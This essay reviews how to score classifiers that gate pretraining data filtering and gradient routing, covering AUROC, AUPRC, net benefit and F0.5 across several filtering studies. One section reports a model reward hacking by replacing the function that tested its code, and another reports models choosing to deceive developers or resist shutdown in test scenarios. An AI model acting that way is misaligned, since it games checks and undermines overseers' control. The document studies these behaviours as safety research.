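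Machine learning papers often recommend AUPRC over AUROC when positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show that rarity isn't a good reason. They derived expressions that make the difference clear:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) · average of FPR(t) ÷ flagged share(t)

Here π is the base rate. Both averages use the scores of the target documents as thresholds t. FPR(t) is the false positive rate at threshold t, and the flagged share is the fraction of all documents scoring above it. AUPRC therefore gives more weight to false alarms at high thresholds, where the gate flags few documents. Setting A flags 2.88% of the invented corpus and setting B flags 0.70%, so the same false positive rate weighs about four times as much at setting B's threshold.

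Swapping an ordinary document with a target document ranked just below it raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more near the top. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two measures should depend on which mistakes do more harm. AUPRC's emphasis on high scores is more useful when false alarms do more harm. When misses do more harm, as under filtering, the important mistakes are target documents with low scores, which AUPRC weights least.

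AUPRC can also favor groups where positives are more common, which matters for routing. McDermott and colleagues prove that if positives are rare enough in one group and the scores there are calibrated, the correction that raises AUPRC most will be in the other group. In a simulation with two groups, selecting for AUPRC improved the ranking in the group with 5% positives and sometimes worsened it in the group with 1%, while selecting for AUROC improved both. Results on four real datasets were mixed when the groups had similar base rates and followed the prediction more closely when the rates were far apart. A developer who selects a gate by AUPRC may therefore improve it on websites full of target data and neglect sources where target documents are scattered.

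AUROC has a different weakness when used to evaluate gates. False positive rates from 0 to 2%, which cover both settings A and B, take up only 2% of the width of the ROC plot. Two classifiers could differ greatly in that range and still have AUROCs within 0.02 of each other.

Researchers disagree about how serious such problems are. Van Calster and colleagues recommend AUROC as an essential measure of how well a model separates two classes, provided nobody uses it to judge whether the model is useful. Christen and colleagues cite work by their coauthor Hand, who argues against ever using AUROC to compare classifiers because it implicitly averages over a different set of thresholds for each one. For a gate, AUROC is good enough for discarding poor classifiers early on, but the developer needs another measure for the final choice.

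### Expected cost

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) matches the metric to the decision that the classifier supports. The choice depends on whether each case can be decided separately or a fixed number must be chosen, and on whether the threshold is known in advance. AUROC and AUPRC suit decisions with a quota of unknown size. If the quota is known, for example because reviewers can read 20,000 documents, precision among the 20,000 highest-scoring documents is enough to rank the classifiers. An automatic gate has no quota, so the appropriate measure is expected cost.

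One convenient form is net benefit, which medical researchers use to decide whether a diagnostic model is worth using. With counts in place of proportions, it is:

net benefit = hits − false alarms · t ÷ (1 − t)

The threshold t expresses the error costs, as in the previous section. Net benefit is measured in correctly flagged target documents, and a gate that flags nothing has a net benefit of zero.

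| Threshold t | A miss costs as much as | Setting A | Setting B | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/101 | 100 false alarms | 8,802 | 5,990 | 100 |
| 5% | 19 false alarms | 7,958 | 5,948 | −42,105 |
| 40% | 1.5 false alarms | −4,200 | 5,340 | −650,000 |
| 50% | 1 false alarm | −10,800 | 5,010 | −980,000 |

Setting A is the better gate when misses do more harm than false alarms, and worse than no gate when the two errors are equally harmful, but its F0.5 is 0.36 in every row. Net benefit also makes the assumption about relative harm explicit, so anyone who disagrees with it can change it and recalculate.

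Developers rarely know the exact cost ratio, but they may be able to give a range. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40% for choosing more extensive surgery. At the commonly recommended 10%, clinicians would accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each one that a patient needs. A safety team could agree on a range for a gate in the same way, then plot the net benefit of each candidate across that range.

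Flores and colleagues turn such a range into a single score by averaging the cost over only the plausible thresholds. The Brier score, which is the average squared error of the probabilities, averages the cost over every threshold from 0 to 1 with equal weight. If a filter should operate at a threshold below 2%, only 2% of that weight falls on the relevant thresholds. Log loss, the kind of loss language models minimise in training, gives extreme thresholds more weight but still includes many irrelevant ones.

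As the previous section explained, expected cost has limits because harms may not be additive and somebody has to supply the costs. But an F-score also implies a pair of costs, and the developer learns them only after finding the classifier's best F-score.

### F0.5 on a gradient-routing gate

In 2026 a researcher used F0.5 to judge a classifier for gradient routing. The researcher wanted to route reward hacking without labelling any of the model's attempts. The model, Qwen3-4B, could cheat on programming problems by replacing the function that tested its solutions.

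The proposed classifier was a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal values. The researcher computed it by running about 20 pairs of cheating and honest solutions through the model and averaging the differences in its internal values. The gate would flag attempts whose internal values pointed strongly in this direction. The case for F0.5 was that routing had already worked with 40% to 50% of the target labels missing, because absorption dealt with the missed examples. Recall therefore seemed less important than ensuring that the examples confidently marked as target data were right.

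In the first training runs, the model cheated on about 32% of test problems without routing, and the deployed model never cheated with the steering vector. But a placebo vector, built from the difference between text about vampires and text about werewolves, also reduced cheating to zero, and a random direction reduced it to 9%.

The cause was a shortcut meant to speed up training. For the first 30 steps, the researcher added about four cheating solutions from another source, and no honest ones, to each batch of roughly 28 of the model's own attempts. The gate could therefore succeed by separating outside text from the model's own, and almost any meaningful direction did that. Without the placebo, the result would have looked like evidence that the vector detected cheating.

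The researcher then tested the vectors on the model's own attempts. The scores below are for vectors taken from four places in the model. The last two places are in LoRA adapters, small sets of added parameters that are trained while the original model stays fixed.

| How the vector was made | Main internal stream | Weight gradients | Adapter input | Adapter output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs written by the researcher | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
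| Pairs written by the model | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Vampire-werewolf placebo | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Fitted to true labels | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

No vector made without labels scored above 0.45, and on weight gradients the placebo scored higher than the researcher's own pairs. A vector fitted to the true labels reached 0.69, so a single direction can contain much more information about cheating than the label-free vectors captured. At both adapter locations, however, the fitted vector scored lower than the model's own pairs, so it isn't always an upper bound. The researcher concluded that steering vectors were not precise enough to act as a gate, and full training runs supported this.

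The F0.5 scores are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they appear. A gate with 40% precision and 90% recall has an F0.5 of 0.45, and so does a gate with 90% precision and 15% recall. The first would send more honest attempts than cheating ones to the removable parameters. The second makes few false alarms, and a training run could test whether 15% recall is enough for absorption. Recall at 90% precision would have distinguished the two. If the gate's scores were calibrated and the researcher had picked the threshold to maximise F0.5, a best F0.5 of 0.45 would mean flagging any attempt with more than a 36% chance of being a cheat, which is a loose standard for a method supposed to flag only confident cases.

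F0.5 also depends on the base rate. If about 40% of the attempts were cheating, flagging every attempt would itself give an F0.5 of 0.45. In reinforcement learning, the share of cheating attempts can easily exceed 40% as the model learns to exploit the loophole.

The researcher next trained a model without a gate. It had two adapters that started in opposite directions along the difference between cheating and honest solutions, in the hope that each would attract its own kind of behaviour. With both adapters on, the trained model cheated at a rate of 0.529. Removing the adapter that started on the cheating side cut this by 63%, to 0.195, and the model then solved 17% of problems honestly. When the starting directions were reversed, the model cheated at a rate of 0.22 after the removal and solved 15%. These results are so close that much of the reduction may have come from removing half of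 the trained parameters, regardless of which half.

The researcher acknowledged that the argument for precision rested on an inference, not an experimental result. The reason given was that experiments in the two main papers on gradient routing had covered only different shares of missing labels, never different shares of false positives. But in an appendix to one of those papers, Shilov and colleagues varied both, deliberately sending a random share of ordinary stories to the removable parameters along with the target stories.

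Their grid covers false positive rates, though, and the precision at a given rate depends on how common the target data are. The target data were Spanish translations of the English stories, so the two classes were about equally common. A gate with 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate has 80% precision on that mixture, but would have about 4% precision if target data made up 1% of the corpus.

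## How much labelling error can data filtering tolerate?

A developer who drops flagged data can usually tolerate many more false positives than misses if other text can replace what the filter removes. One filter for hazardous biology probably removed about eight ordinary documents for each target document, yet the trained model's general ability barely changed. In other uses of filtering, false positives can matter more than misses when a miss does little lasting harm or a removed example contains something the model could have used.

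### A keyword list that removed 8% of the corpus

Shilov and colleagues quoted 44% precision and 98% recall for the biology filter of O'Brien and colleagues. Those figures describe only the filter's first stage, a keyword list. A large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted candidate terms from 15,231 research papers on dual-use biology, and 6,178 made the final list. A term qualified if at least 40% of its occurrences in a collection of biology papers were in hazardous ones, so the list included ordinary terms such as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells".

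Neither figure applies to the corpus. About 36% of the test documents were target data, a far higher share than in web text. The keyword list had also already flagged every web page in the test set, so none of those pages could count as a miss. The 98% recall therefore applies only to research papers and rewritten versions of them, and recall on ordinary web pages is unknown.

Precision on web pages was probably much lower than 44%. Llama classified about 75,000 web documents that the keyword list had flagged, and labelled only 11% as target data. If that sample is typical, about 30 million of the 34.5 million documents removed before pretraining were ordinary. The false positive rate would then be about 7.5%, almost four times the rate for setting A in the invented corpus.

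O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered either by the keyword list alone or by the list followed by a second classifier, which could return flagged documents to training. Training ended with a shorter stage that used a higher share of scientific text. The biothreat score below averages two sets of four-option questions, on which guessing would get 25%. The last column averages MMLU, a broad exam, with three other general tests.

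| Filter | Biothreat questions | MMLU | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list throughout | 29.9% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list, plus the classifier in the final stage | 30.4% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Keyword list and classifier throughout | 30.5% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

Adding the classifier in the final stage cut the share of documents removed there from 9.4% to 5.0%. The biothreat score barely changed, and the MMLU score regained most of its earlier loss. The keyword list's false positives therefore seem to have hurt general performance slightly. With one model per filter, differences of a point or two could also be chance. Most of the rise in the general average comes from a single test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

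O'Brien and colleagues also set the second classifier's threshold to favor recall, removing any document with a passage that scored above 0.0105. If the scores were accurate probabilities, that threshold would weight a miss 94 times as heavily as a false alarm. At a threshold of 0.5, the two-stage filter removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents. The comparison above doesn't include a model trained at that setting, so it doesn't show how much recall the filter could have given up before biothreat knowledge returned.

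### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter can score well on its test and still let through a lot of the data it is meant to remove. The document classifier that Rathi and Radford built to find medical text had an F1 of 0.94 on test documents, and their token classifier had an F1 of 0.89 on test tokens. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Because 37% of all documents were more than one-tenth medical, at least 19% of documents had that much medical text and still went into training. The document classifier was the worse filter despite its higher F1, because its test counted a label as fully correct even if it was right for only most of a mixed document.

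At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed about a thirtieth of the training compute to match a document-filtered model's loss on medical text. It needed about one seven-thousandth to match a model trained with the stricter form of token filtering, which hides flagged tokens as well as masking their loss. Models trained with either kind of filter scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, but not in less related subjects.

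Rathi and Radford set both classifiers' thresholds to maximise F1 so that the comparison would be fair. By the formula for F-score thresholds, this weights a false alarm about 0.8 times as heavily as a miss for the token classifier and 0.9 times for the document classifier. Their main results therefore come from gates that only slightly favoured recall, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' filter favoured it more.

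### Random label noise

Rathi and Radford measured how much errors matter by randomly flipping some of their best token classifier's labels in both directions. The classifier already disagreed with 11% of the reference labels, and flipping 10% of its labels raises that to about 19%. They trained models with up to 521 million parameters at each noise level. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective at keeping medicine out, and further increases had progressively smaller effects.

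The flips created both false positives and misses, but the misses must account for nearly all of this effect, since false positives only remove ordinary tokens, and that doesn't teach a model medicine. The shape of the curve also fits the earlier two-parameter model, in which the first few misses cause the most damage under filtering.

The timing of misses also matters. In another experiment, Rathi and Radford started filtering 40% of the way through training, and the filter was about ten times less effective by their compute measure. A developer who improves a classifier halfway through a training run therefore gets much less than half the benefit of using the better classifier from the start.

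### Trading precision for recall

A developer with a mediocre classifier can lower its threshold so that it removes more text. Rathi and Radford argue that this works if the model being trained is large enough. An aggressive filter removes nearly all the medical text and much of the ordinary text, but a larger model can learn more from the ordinary text that remains. In their experiment, more aggressive filtering moved the larger models closer to the goal of being poor at medicine and good at other subjects, but it also made the models worse at everything for their size.

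The experiment is weaker evidence about poor classifiers than it appears, because Rathi and Radford lowered the threshold of their best classifier and did not repeat the test with a bad one. That classifier's scores still ranked tokens well, so the filter reached high recall after removing fewer tokens than a bad classifier would have to. This holds even though its precision could be as low as a bad classifier's. If about a tenth of the tokens were medical, removing half of all tokens would mean a precision of 20% at most. The largest model in this test had 521 million parameters, so the claim that enough scale makes up for a poor classifier rests on extrapolating the trend to larger models.

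Another of their experiments suggests that how well a classifier ranks tokens still matters. They set six classifiers, with F1 scores from 0.81 to 0.89, to flag exactly 20% of tokens each, and the better classifiers made better filters. When the share of tokens removed is fixed, a developer can raise recall only by improving the classifier.

Errors in the labels used to *train* a token classifier were easier to tolerate. Token classifiers trained on sentence or document labels, with each token given the label of its sentence or document, were only slightly worse filters than those trained on token labels. A large token classifier trained on a small one's predictions also outperformed the small one, but a large document classifier trained the same way did worse than its smaller counterpart.

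Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse if very large models can learn a dangerous capability from the few examples the filter misses. Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments make that warning more plausible.

### Training against the flagged data

The best threshold changes when the developer does something more drastic than dropping flagged text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of a web corpus and also trained their models to predict some of those documents worse, by taking one step of gradient ascent on the removed text every 50 training steps. The negative multiplier in gradient routing uses the same idea.

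The same classifier selected documents to remove from the corpus and documents to use for gradient ascent, with a different threshold for each. The filter removed the highest-scoring 20% of the corpus, with a recall of 99% and a precision of 45%. The threshold with the best F1 would have left 15% of medical documents in training. Gradient ascent used only the top 5%, with a precision of 94% and a recall of 51%, because it would also train the model to do worse on any non-medical documents in that set.

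The text between the two thresholds makes up 15% of the corpus, and these figures imply that about 29% of it is medical. Glarou and Jaggi did not train on this text or against it. Dropping uncertain text was their version of abstention, and they could do this because plenty of other text remained.

Adding gradient ascent to filtering made medical knowledge harder to restore. A filtered model with about 1 billion parameters needed further training on 0.10 million tokens of medical research to match an unfiltered model's loss on such text. With gradient ascent as well, it needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many but still only 0.01% of the number used in pretraining. The combination left loss on general text 0.01 above the unfiltered model's, whereas filtering alone left it 0.02 below.

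The damage was greater in biology, where loss on the correct answers to questions rose by 0.44 under filtering and by 0.59 when gradient ascent was added, compared with the unfiltered model. Some of that damage probably comes from false positives and some from real overlap between the subjects. Glarou and Jaggi did not systematically vary the classifier's quality, so their results can't separate the two causes or show how quickly the damage would grow at lower precision.

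In smaller models, gradient ascent on only the medical tokens within the selected documents reduced the damage to biology but made the models easier to retrain on medicine. Flagging too little therefore has a drawback even when precision is the priority. Gradient ascent also can't directly correct the filter's misses, because it isn't applied to the missed documents. It helps with those only if unlearning from other medical documents carries over to them.

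### Filtering for behaviour instead of knowledge

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) filtered pretraining data to change how a model tends to behave. They suspected that models learn to act badly partly from text about AI systems that do. Their keyword filter covered general discussion of AI as well as hostile portrayals of non-human intelligences, such as HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced by repeating documents that had passed.

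They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or resisting shutdown. The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On scenarios from a separate set of textbooks, the rates were 40% and 22%.

A filter this broad favours recall, and it probably removed favourable descriptions of AI along with hostile ones. Those false positives may have done considerable harm. When Tice and colleagues left the corpus unfiltered and added synthetic stories and articles about well-behaved AI, making up about 1% of the training data, the misaligned rate fell to 9%. Combining the filter with the added documents did about as well as adding the documents alone.

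A miss is therefore less serious here than when filtering biology, because good examples can outweigh bad ones, whereas extra text about harmless biology doesn't make a laboratory protocol untrue. O'Brien and colleagues had proposed a similar distinction, and suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge from a small share of documents and less well on general tendencies such as toxicity.

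### When a miss costs almost nothing

Quality filters remove text that looks useless, but a large enough model can ignore or even learn from much of it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared 670 million tokens of raw text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, seemed unlikely ever to do better when trained on the raw text than on four of the filtered versions. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best when trained on the raw text for long enough.

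Mohri and colleagues then deliberately added junk documents to the training data. Documents made of random letter strings did little harm to the larger models. Documents with their words in random order eventually helped a 330-million-parameter model, except at the largest amount, eight times the original text. In that case, the model was still improving when training stopped. A shuffled sentence about France and Paris still contains both words, which may be enough to teach the model the connection.

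One proposed explanation is that a large model can handle bad text with components that don't interfere with those it uses for good text. In a simplified linear model, this interference provably disappears once the model has enough capacity to represent every task separately. A missed junk document then wastes only the compute spent on it, while a false positive removes something the model could have learned.

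When a filter targets hazardous knowledge, a model's ability to learn from shuffled documents makes misses worse, because the model can probably also learn from fragments of hazardous text that the filter leaves behind.

Compute still limits how far developers can follow this advice. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the raw text overtook a standard filtered version after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, but only after about ten passes through a 10-billion-token sample. Mohri and colleagues project that raw text would overtake filtered text on a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs. Below that level, training on junk wastes compute that could go to better text.

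False statements may affect a model differently from junk. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model shown enough pages naming Copenhagen as the capital of France would learn that error. They searched Common Crawl for pages related to questions from four exam subjects and found more than ten times as many pages supporting the correct answers as contradicting them, so such errors may be too rare to need a filter.

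### Removing copies of test questions

Developers also filter training data to remove copies of the questions they will later use to test the model. *What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) compares 16 collections of mathematics problems, totalling 1.67 million items, with six benchmarks. One common method converts each problem into a list of numbers representing its meaning and removes any problem too similar to a benchmark question.

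Before looking at any labels, Xin required the similarity threshold to reach 90% precision on a calibration sample, with uncertain cases counted as errors. The best of the five candidate thresholds reached only 21%, so Xin selected none. At the loosest threshold, reviewers found that 52 of 59 sampled removals were different problems rather than copies. Mathematics problems often reuse a template with new numbers, and a similarity score can't reliably distinguish such a variant from a copy.

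The failure was partly due to how Xin built the rules. Each one also removed any problem that shared enough wording with a benchmark question, and this wording rule alone had a precision of only 18% on the calibration sample. At the strictest similarity threshold, the combined rule made no more false alarms than the wording rule alone, so the similarity score added only correct removals. A test of the similarity score alone might have given a different result, though with low recall.

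A rule that used a language model to judge doubtful pairs did much better. On collections held out of the calibration sample, it reached 98% precision and 98% recall among the candidate pairs. When uncertain cases were counted as errors, its precision was 94% on those collections and 81% on the calibration sample. The rule removed 1,314 problems in total, while the loosest similarity threshold removed 16,067. Xin trained no models, so the effect of removing those problems is unknown.

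### Why similar filters get opposite verdicts

O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list and Xin's loosest threshold probably had about the same precision, with roughly one in ten removals correct. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on the filtered corpus, but the threshold failed Xin's rule.

| Target data | Action | Precision | Recall | False alarms per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, keyword list | Drop | about 11% on web pages | 98% on papers | about 8 |
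| Medical documents | Drop | 45% | 99% | 1.2 |
| Medical documents | Train against | 94% | 51% | 0.06 |
| Copied test questions, loosest threshold | Drop (rejected) | about 10% | at least 99% of candidates | about 10 |
| Copied test questions, language-model judge | Drop | 98% | 98% of candidates | 0.02 |

The amount of ordinary data lost doesn't explain the difference. If Xin's sampled error rate held across the whole collection, the loosest threshold would remove about 14,000 ordinary problems, less than 1% of the total. The keyword list probably removed ordinary data amounting to more than 7% of its corpus.

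The harm from a miss explains more. A copied question in the training data may inflate the score on one benchmark item, and a developer who finds the copy later can exclude that item from the results. A missed document about a pathogen changes what the model can do, which is much harder to undo. Xin's 90% target was also fixed in advance, not derived from measured error costs. Based on those costs alone, a developer who badly needed a clean benchmark could reasonably accept much lower precision.

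The number of flagged items determines whether a careful second check is practical. Xin's search produced about 22,000 candidate pairs, few enough for a language model to examine the doubtful ones. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list flagged more than 34 million documents, so they needed a small classifier for the second stage. Building and running their most compute-intensive filter still took less than 1% of the compute used in training.

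The harm from a false alarm also depends on whether the developer has spare text. O'Brien and colleagues had enough to train their filtered models for the same number of tokens with very little repetition. A developer who already plans to use nearly all the available text has to repeat what remains after filtering, and Mohri and colleagues' experiments suggest that large models then perform worse. Larger models may also learn more from each missed document. Both errors could therefore do more harm as models grow, and moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other. Reducing the harm from both requires a more accurate classifier or a training method that is less sensitive to its errors, such as the gradient routing that outperformed filtering in Shilov and colleagues' tests with imperfect labels.

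## How much labelling error can gradient routing tolerate?

Gradient routing works well even when the gate misses a large share of the target data, at least if the misses are random. In one experiment the gate missed a fifth of the target data, and the finished model had learned about as much as an ordinary model would learn from 0.7% of the missed text. Much less is known about false positives, because the experiment that varied them used a corpus in which half the stories were target data. Routing also somewhat reduces the model's ordinary ability, even when every label is correct.

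### The first experiments with missing labels

In 2024, Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on 400,000 short children's stories. The target data were the about 20% of stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodlands. They labelled only some of these and treated the other target stories as ordinary. The removable parameters were 64 extra MLP units in each of the first five layers. After deleting those units, they repaired the model with a step or two of training on 64 ordinary stories.

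Whenever labels were missing, routing raised the loss on target stories more than filtering did. The online essay *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* estimates from the paper's graph that, with half the labels, routing raised the loss by about 0.5 and filtering by about 0.3. With a quarter of the labels, it estimates increases of about 0.25 and 0.15. The loss was still higher with routing than with filtering after further training on 64 target stories, which tests how easily the lost knowledge comes back.

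Some of the rise came from general damage to the model. Cloud and colleagues published sample texts from models they had trained on more stories. Given a prompt about a big oak tree, a model that had never seen target stories wrote fluently about something else, turning the oak into a character called Bob who goes shopping for thread, while the routed model wrote broken sentences. Routing still caused the effect, because deleting the same extra units from a model trained without routing made almost no difference.

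With complete labels, filtering was the hardest method to undo. After an adjustment for the general damage it did to the model, routing resisted retraining only about as well as RMU, a method that corrupts a finished model's internal representations of the target data. A little retraining reversed most of RMU's effect.

The larger virology experiment tested low recall more severely, because Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 tokens, including "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine". The lasting rise in loss on hazardous text was 0.18, and it was still 0.17 when they left those 20 tokens out of the measurement, so routing affected more than the flagged words. They did not train a filtered model, so the experiment can't show whether filtering would have removed more.

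### Redirecting errors after training

*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to image classifiers that have already learned from corrupted data. It assumes that the developer has found only some of the corrupted images, and the share found corresponds to a gate's recall. REM adds new neurons to the network and pushes the original parameters away from the known corrupted images. It then trains on the whole dataset again, sending all the known corrupted images along one shared path through the new neurons, in the hope that undiscovered ones will use those neurons too. Finally, it deletes the new neurons.

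The main tests used 1,000 corrupted CIFAR-10 images, of which 10% to 100% had been discovered. Each method's score was its accuracy on the corrupted images, judged by their true labels, multiplied by its accuracy on clean test images. REM averaged 73.4, while a network retrained from scratch without the discovered images averaged 48.5. Both classified about 90.5% of clean images correctly, so REM's higher score came from its accuracy on the corrupted images.

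Retraining without the discovered images is data filtering with imperfect recall. It did worst when the corruption followed a regular pattern, such as a visual trigger that always led to the same wrong class. A network can learn the whole pattern from a few remaining examples, but it learns little from a random wrong label beyond that one image. When a developer removes a coherent subject, the missed documents will probably behave more like the trigger images than like random wrong labels.

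REM is weaker evidence for routing than its overall score suggests. A version without the redirection step still pushed the network away from known bad examples and scored 69.8, keeping most of REM's lead over retraining, although Schoepf and colleagues call redirection essential. They also assumed that every discovered example was corrupted, so they did not test the effect of false positives.

### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

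Shilov and colleagues ran a more controlled test of missed data with SGTM, their version of gradient routing, which uses a separate set of data confidently labelled as ordinary. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target data. They knew the language of every story, so they could hide any share of the Spanish labels. In each block, the removable parameters were one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP units.

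SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering at every miss rate above zero, and its results changed little until more than 20% of the Spanish was unflagged. It also beat the older version of gradient routing on both languages. When the gate missed only 1% of the Spanish, SGTM came close to a model that had never seen any. However, its English was only as good as the filtered model's had been 80% of the way through training, so a developer would give up roughly a fifth of the English training to remove the Spanish that filtering leaves behind.

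To measure leakage, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. They then looked up how much Spanish gave an ordinary model the same Spanish loss as the SGTM model:

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need ÷ unflagged Spanish tokens

With 20% of the Spanish unflagged, the SGTM model saw 144 million unflagged Spanish tokens. An ordinary model needed 965,000 to reach the same loss, so leakage was about 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition. By this measure, a filter would have needed a recall of about 99.87% to match routing with 80% recall, missing no more than 965,000 of the corpus's 718 million Spanish tokens.

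Leakage in this model stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unflagged. With 40% unflagged and 2% leakage, the model would have learned as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from about 5.7 million Spanish tokens. In a large corpus, a low leakage rate can therefore still be equivalent to training on a lot of target data.

The measure may also understate leakage. Ablation can leave a model giving Spanish words extremely low probabilities, which raises its loss even if it stores as much Spanish as before. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other results by training a small adjustment to the output probabilities, but they didn't apply the correction to the leakage measurements. They also didn't test how quickly the bilingual model could relearn Spanish, so any Spanish it still stored but could no longer use would count as absent.

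### Why larger models leaked less

Shilov and colleagues compared models with 8, 18, 34 and 64 million parameters and found less leakage in the larger ones at every miss rate. They used the same number of removable heads and MLP units in every model, so these made up a smaller share of the larger models. If the trend continued, gates for very large models could miss more target data without doing more harm.

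But the larger models also trained for longer, which can lower leakage by itself. The 64-million-parameter model took about eight times as many steps as the 8-million-parameter one. In the earlier two-parameter model, with a recall of 0.8 and a learning rate of 0.01, leakage is about 62% after 100 target examples, 9% after 1,000 and 3% after 3,000. It falls because later misses add to the denominator but barely change the kept parameter.

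Developers usually train larger models on more data, so leakage might fall in practice under either explanation. The difference matters for predicting leakage in a large model trained on little target data. An experiment that varied model size and training length separately could show which explanation is right.

### Where unflagged Spanish updates the model

Shilov and colleagues also measured which parameters an unflagged story would change. They took an SGTM model trained with perfect labels, turned off all the masks and computed gradients on test stories. For each group of parameters, they divided the size of the gradient by the size of the parameters.

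Spanish stories produced much larger relative gradients in the removable parameters than English stories did, which fits the absorption hypothesis. In the kept parameters, however, the gradients from English stories were only slightly larger than those from Spanish stories, so it is unclear why these parameters learn so little Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients may matter as well as their size.

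The measurement also can't show whether the removable parameters shrink the gradients that the kept parameters receive from missed examples, as they would under absorption. That would require comparing those gradients with the ones in a filtered model, which has no removable parameters. And because the model had been trained with perfect labels, the test couldn't show how well specialisation develops when the gate misses examples from the start.

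### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The second SGTM experiment used a real classifier's labelling errors. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and labelled the articles with Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Each article got a single label, so some biology went unflagged in articles with other labels. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens.

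The table compares SGTM with two filters. The weak filter dropped biology articles, and the strict filter also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. Each model's compute penalty is the share of training compute that an ordinary model could do without and still match the tested model's loss. The penalty should be high on biology and low on everything else.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and earth science | General subjects |
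|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative penalties arise because the filtered models trained on extra general articles in place of the dropped ones. The paper gives SGTM's general penalty as 5% in one place and 6% in another, but the difference is too small to matter here.

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge, but the weak filter did better on everything else, by a wide margin on the neighbouring subjects. The case for SGTM compares models at the same loss on the subjects to be kept. At any such loss, SGTM left less biology knowledge in the model than either filter did. But matching the finished SGTM model this way means comparing it with a filtered model partway through training. That comparison is fair if the developer can train for longer to make up for SGTM's worse performance on the subjects to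 be kept. With a fixed training budget, the developer has to choose between the finished models in the table.

A repeat of the experiment with military topics as the target gave much the same pattern.

To test whether the biology knowledge was really gone, Shilov and colleagues then trained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched the unfiltered model's.

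| Method | Steps to relearn biology | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The corpus contained about 137 million biology tokens, so the SGTM model needed about two thirds of that amount to catch up. This is good evidence that most of the knowledge was absent, not just suppressed. Because the SGTM model was slightly worse overall to begin with, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that matched it on general subjects. The SGTM model then took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model. However, its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that ablation had hidden some of the knowledge rather than removed it.

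The removable parameters had not learned biology well either. Before ablation, the SGTM model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology. A looser version, with more removable units and some parameters that both kinds of text could update, lowered this to 30%. But its penalty after ablation was 88%, so it removed less biology than either filter. A developer who also wants a capable biology model for vetted users may have to accept more leakage into the public model.

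### What the error grid tests

All these experiments measure misses, but the bilingual error grid also covers false positives. At each setting, Shilov and colleagues flagged random shares of the Spanish and English stories, then trained one model with SGTM and another with filtering.

SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did except when recall was perfect, and its advantage was especially large at recalls between 40% and 80%. It was worse than filtering at English across most of the grid, but that gap narrowed as the classifier got worse.

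The grid reports only the difference between the two methods' losses, so the narrowing gap doesn't show that SGTM tolerates false positives. The gap also shrinks if both methods get worse but filtering does so faster. For example, if adding false positives raised the English loss from 1.50 to 1.70 under filtering and from 1.60 to 1.75 under SGTM, the gap would halve from 0.10 to 0.05 even though SGTM had become worse at English. Without the separate losses, a developer can't tell how much each extra false positive reduces ordinary ability under routing.

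The design also put filtering at a disadvantage. The filtered models made a single pass through the remaining data, so every false positive shortened their training. In the Wikipedia experiment, the filtered models instead trained on other articles to make up the lost steps. A developer with spare text would do the same, and false positives would then harm the filtered models less than they did in the grid.

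SGTM was also protected because its confident ordinary set was always a random tenth of the true English stories, however bad the simulated classifier was. The model therefore always trained on some English in its deployed form, and no Spanish entered the set where a miss does the most harm. A developer who built that set with the same faulty classifier would have neither guarantee.

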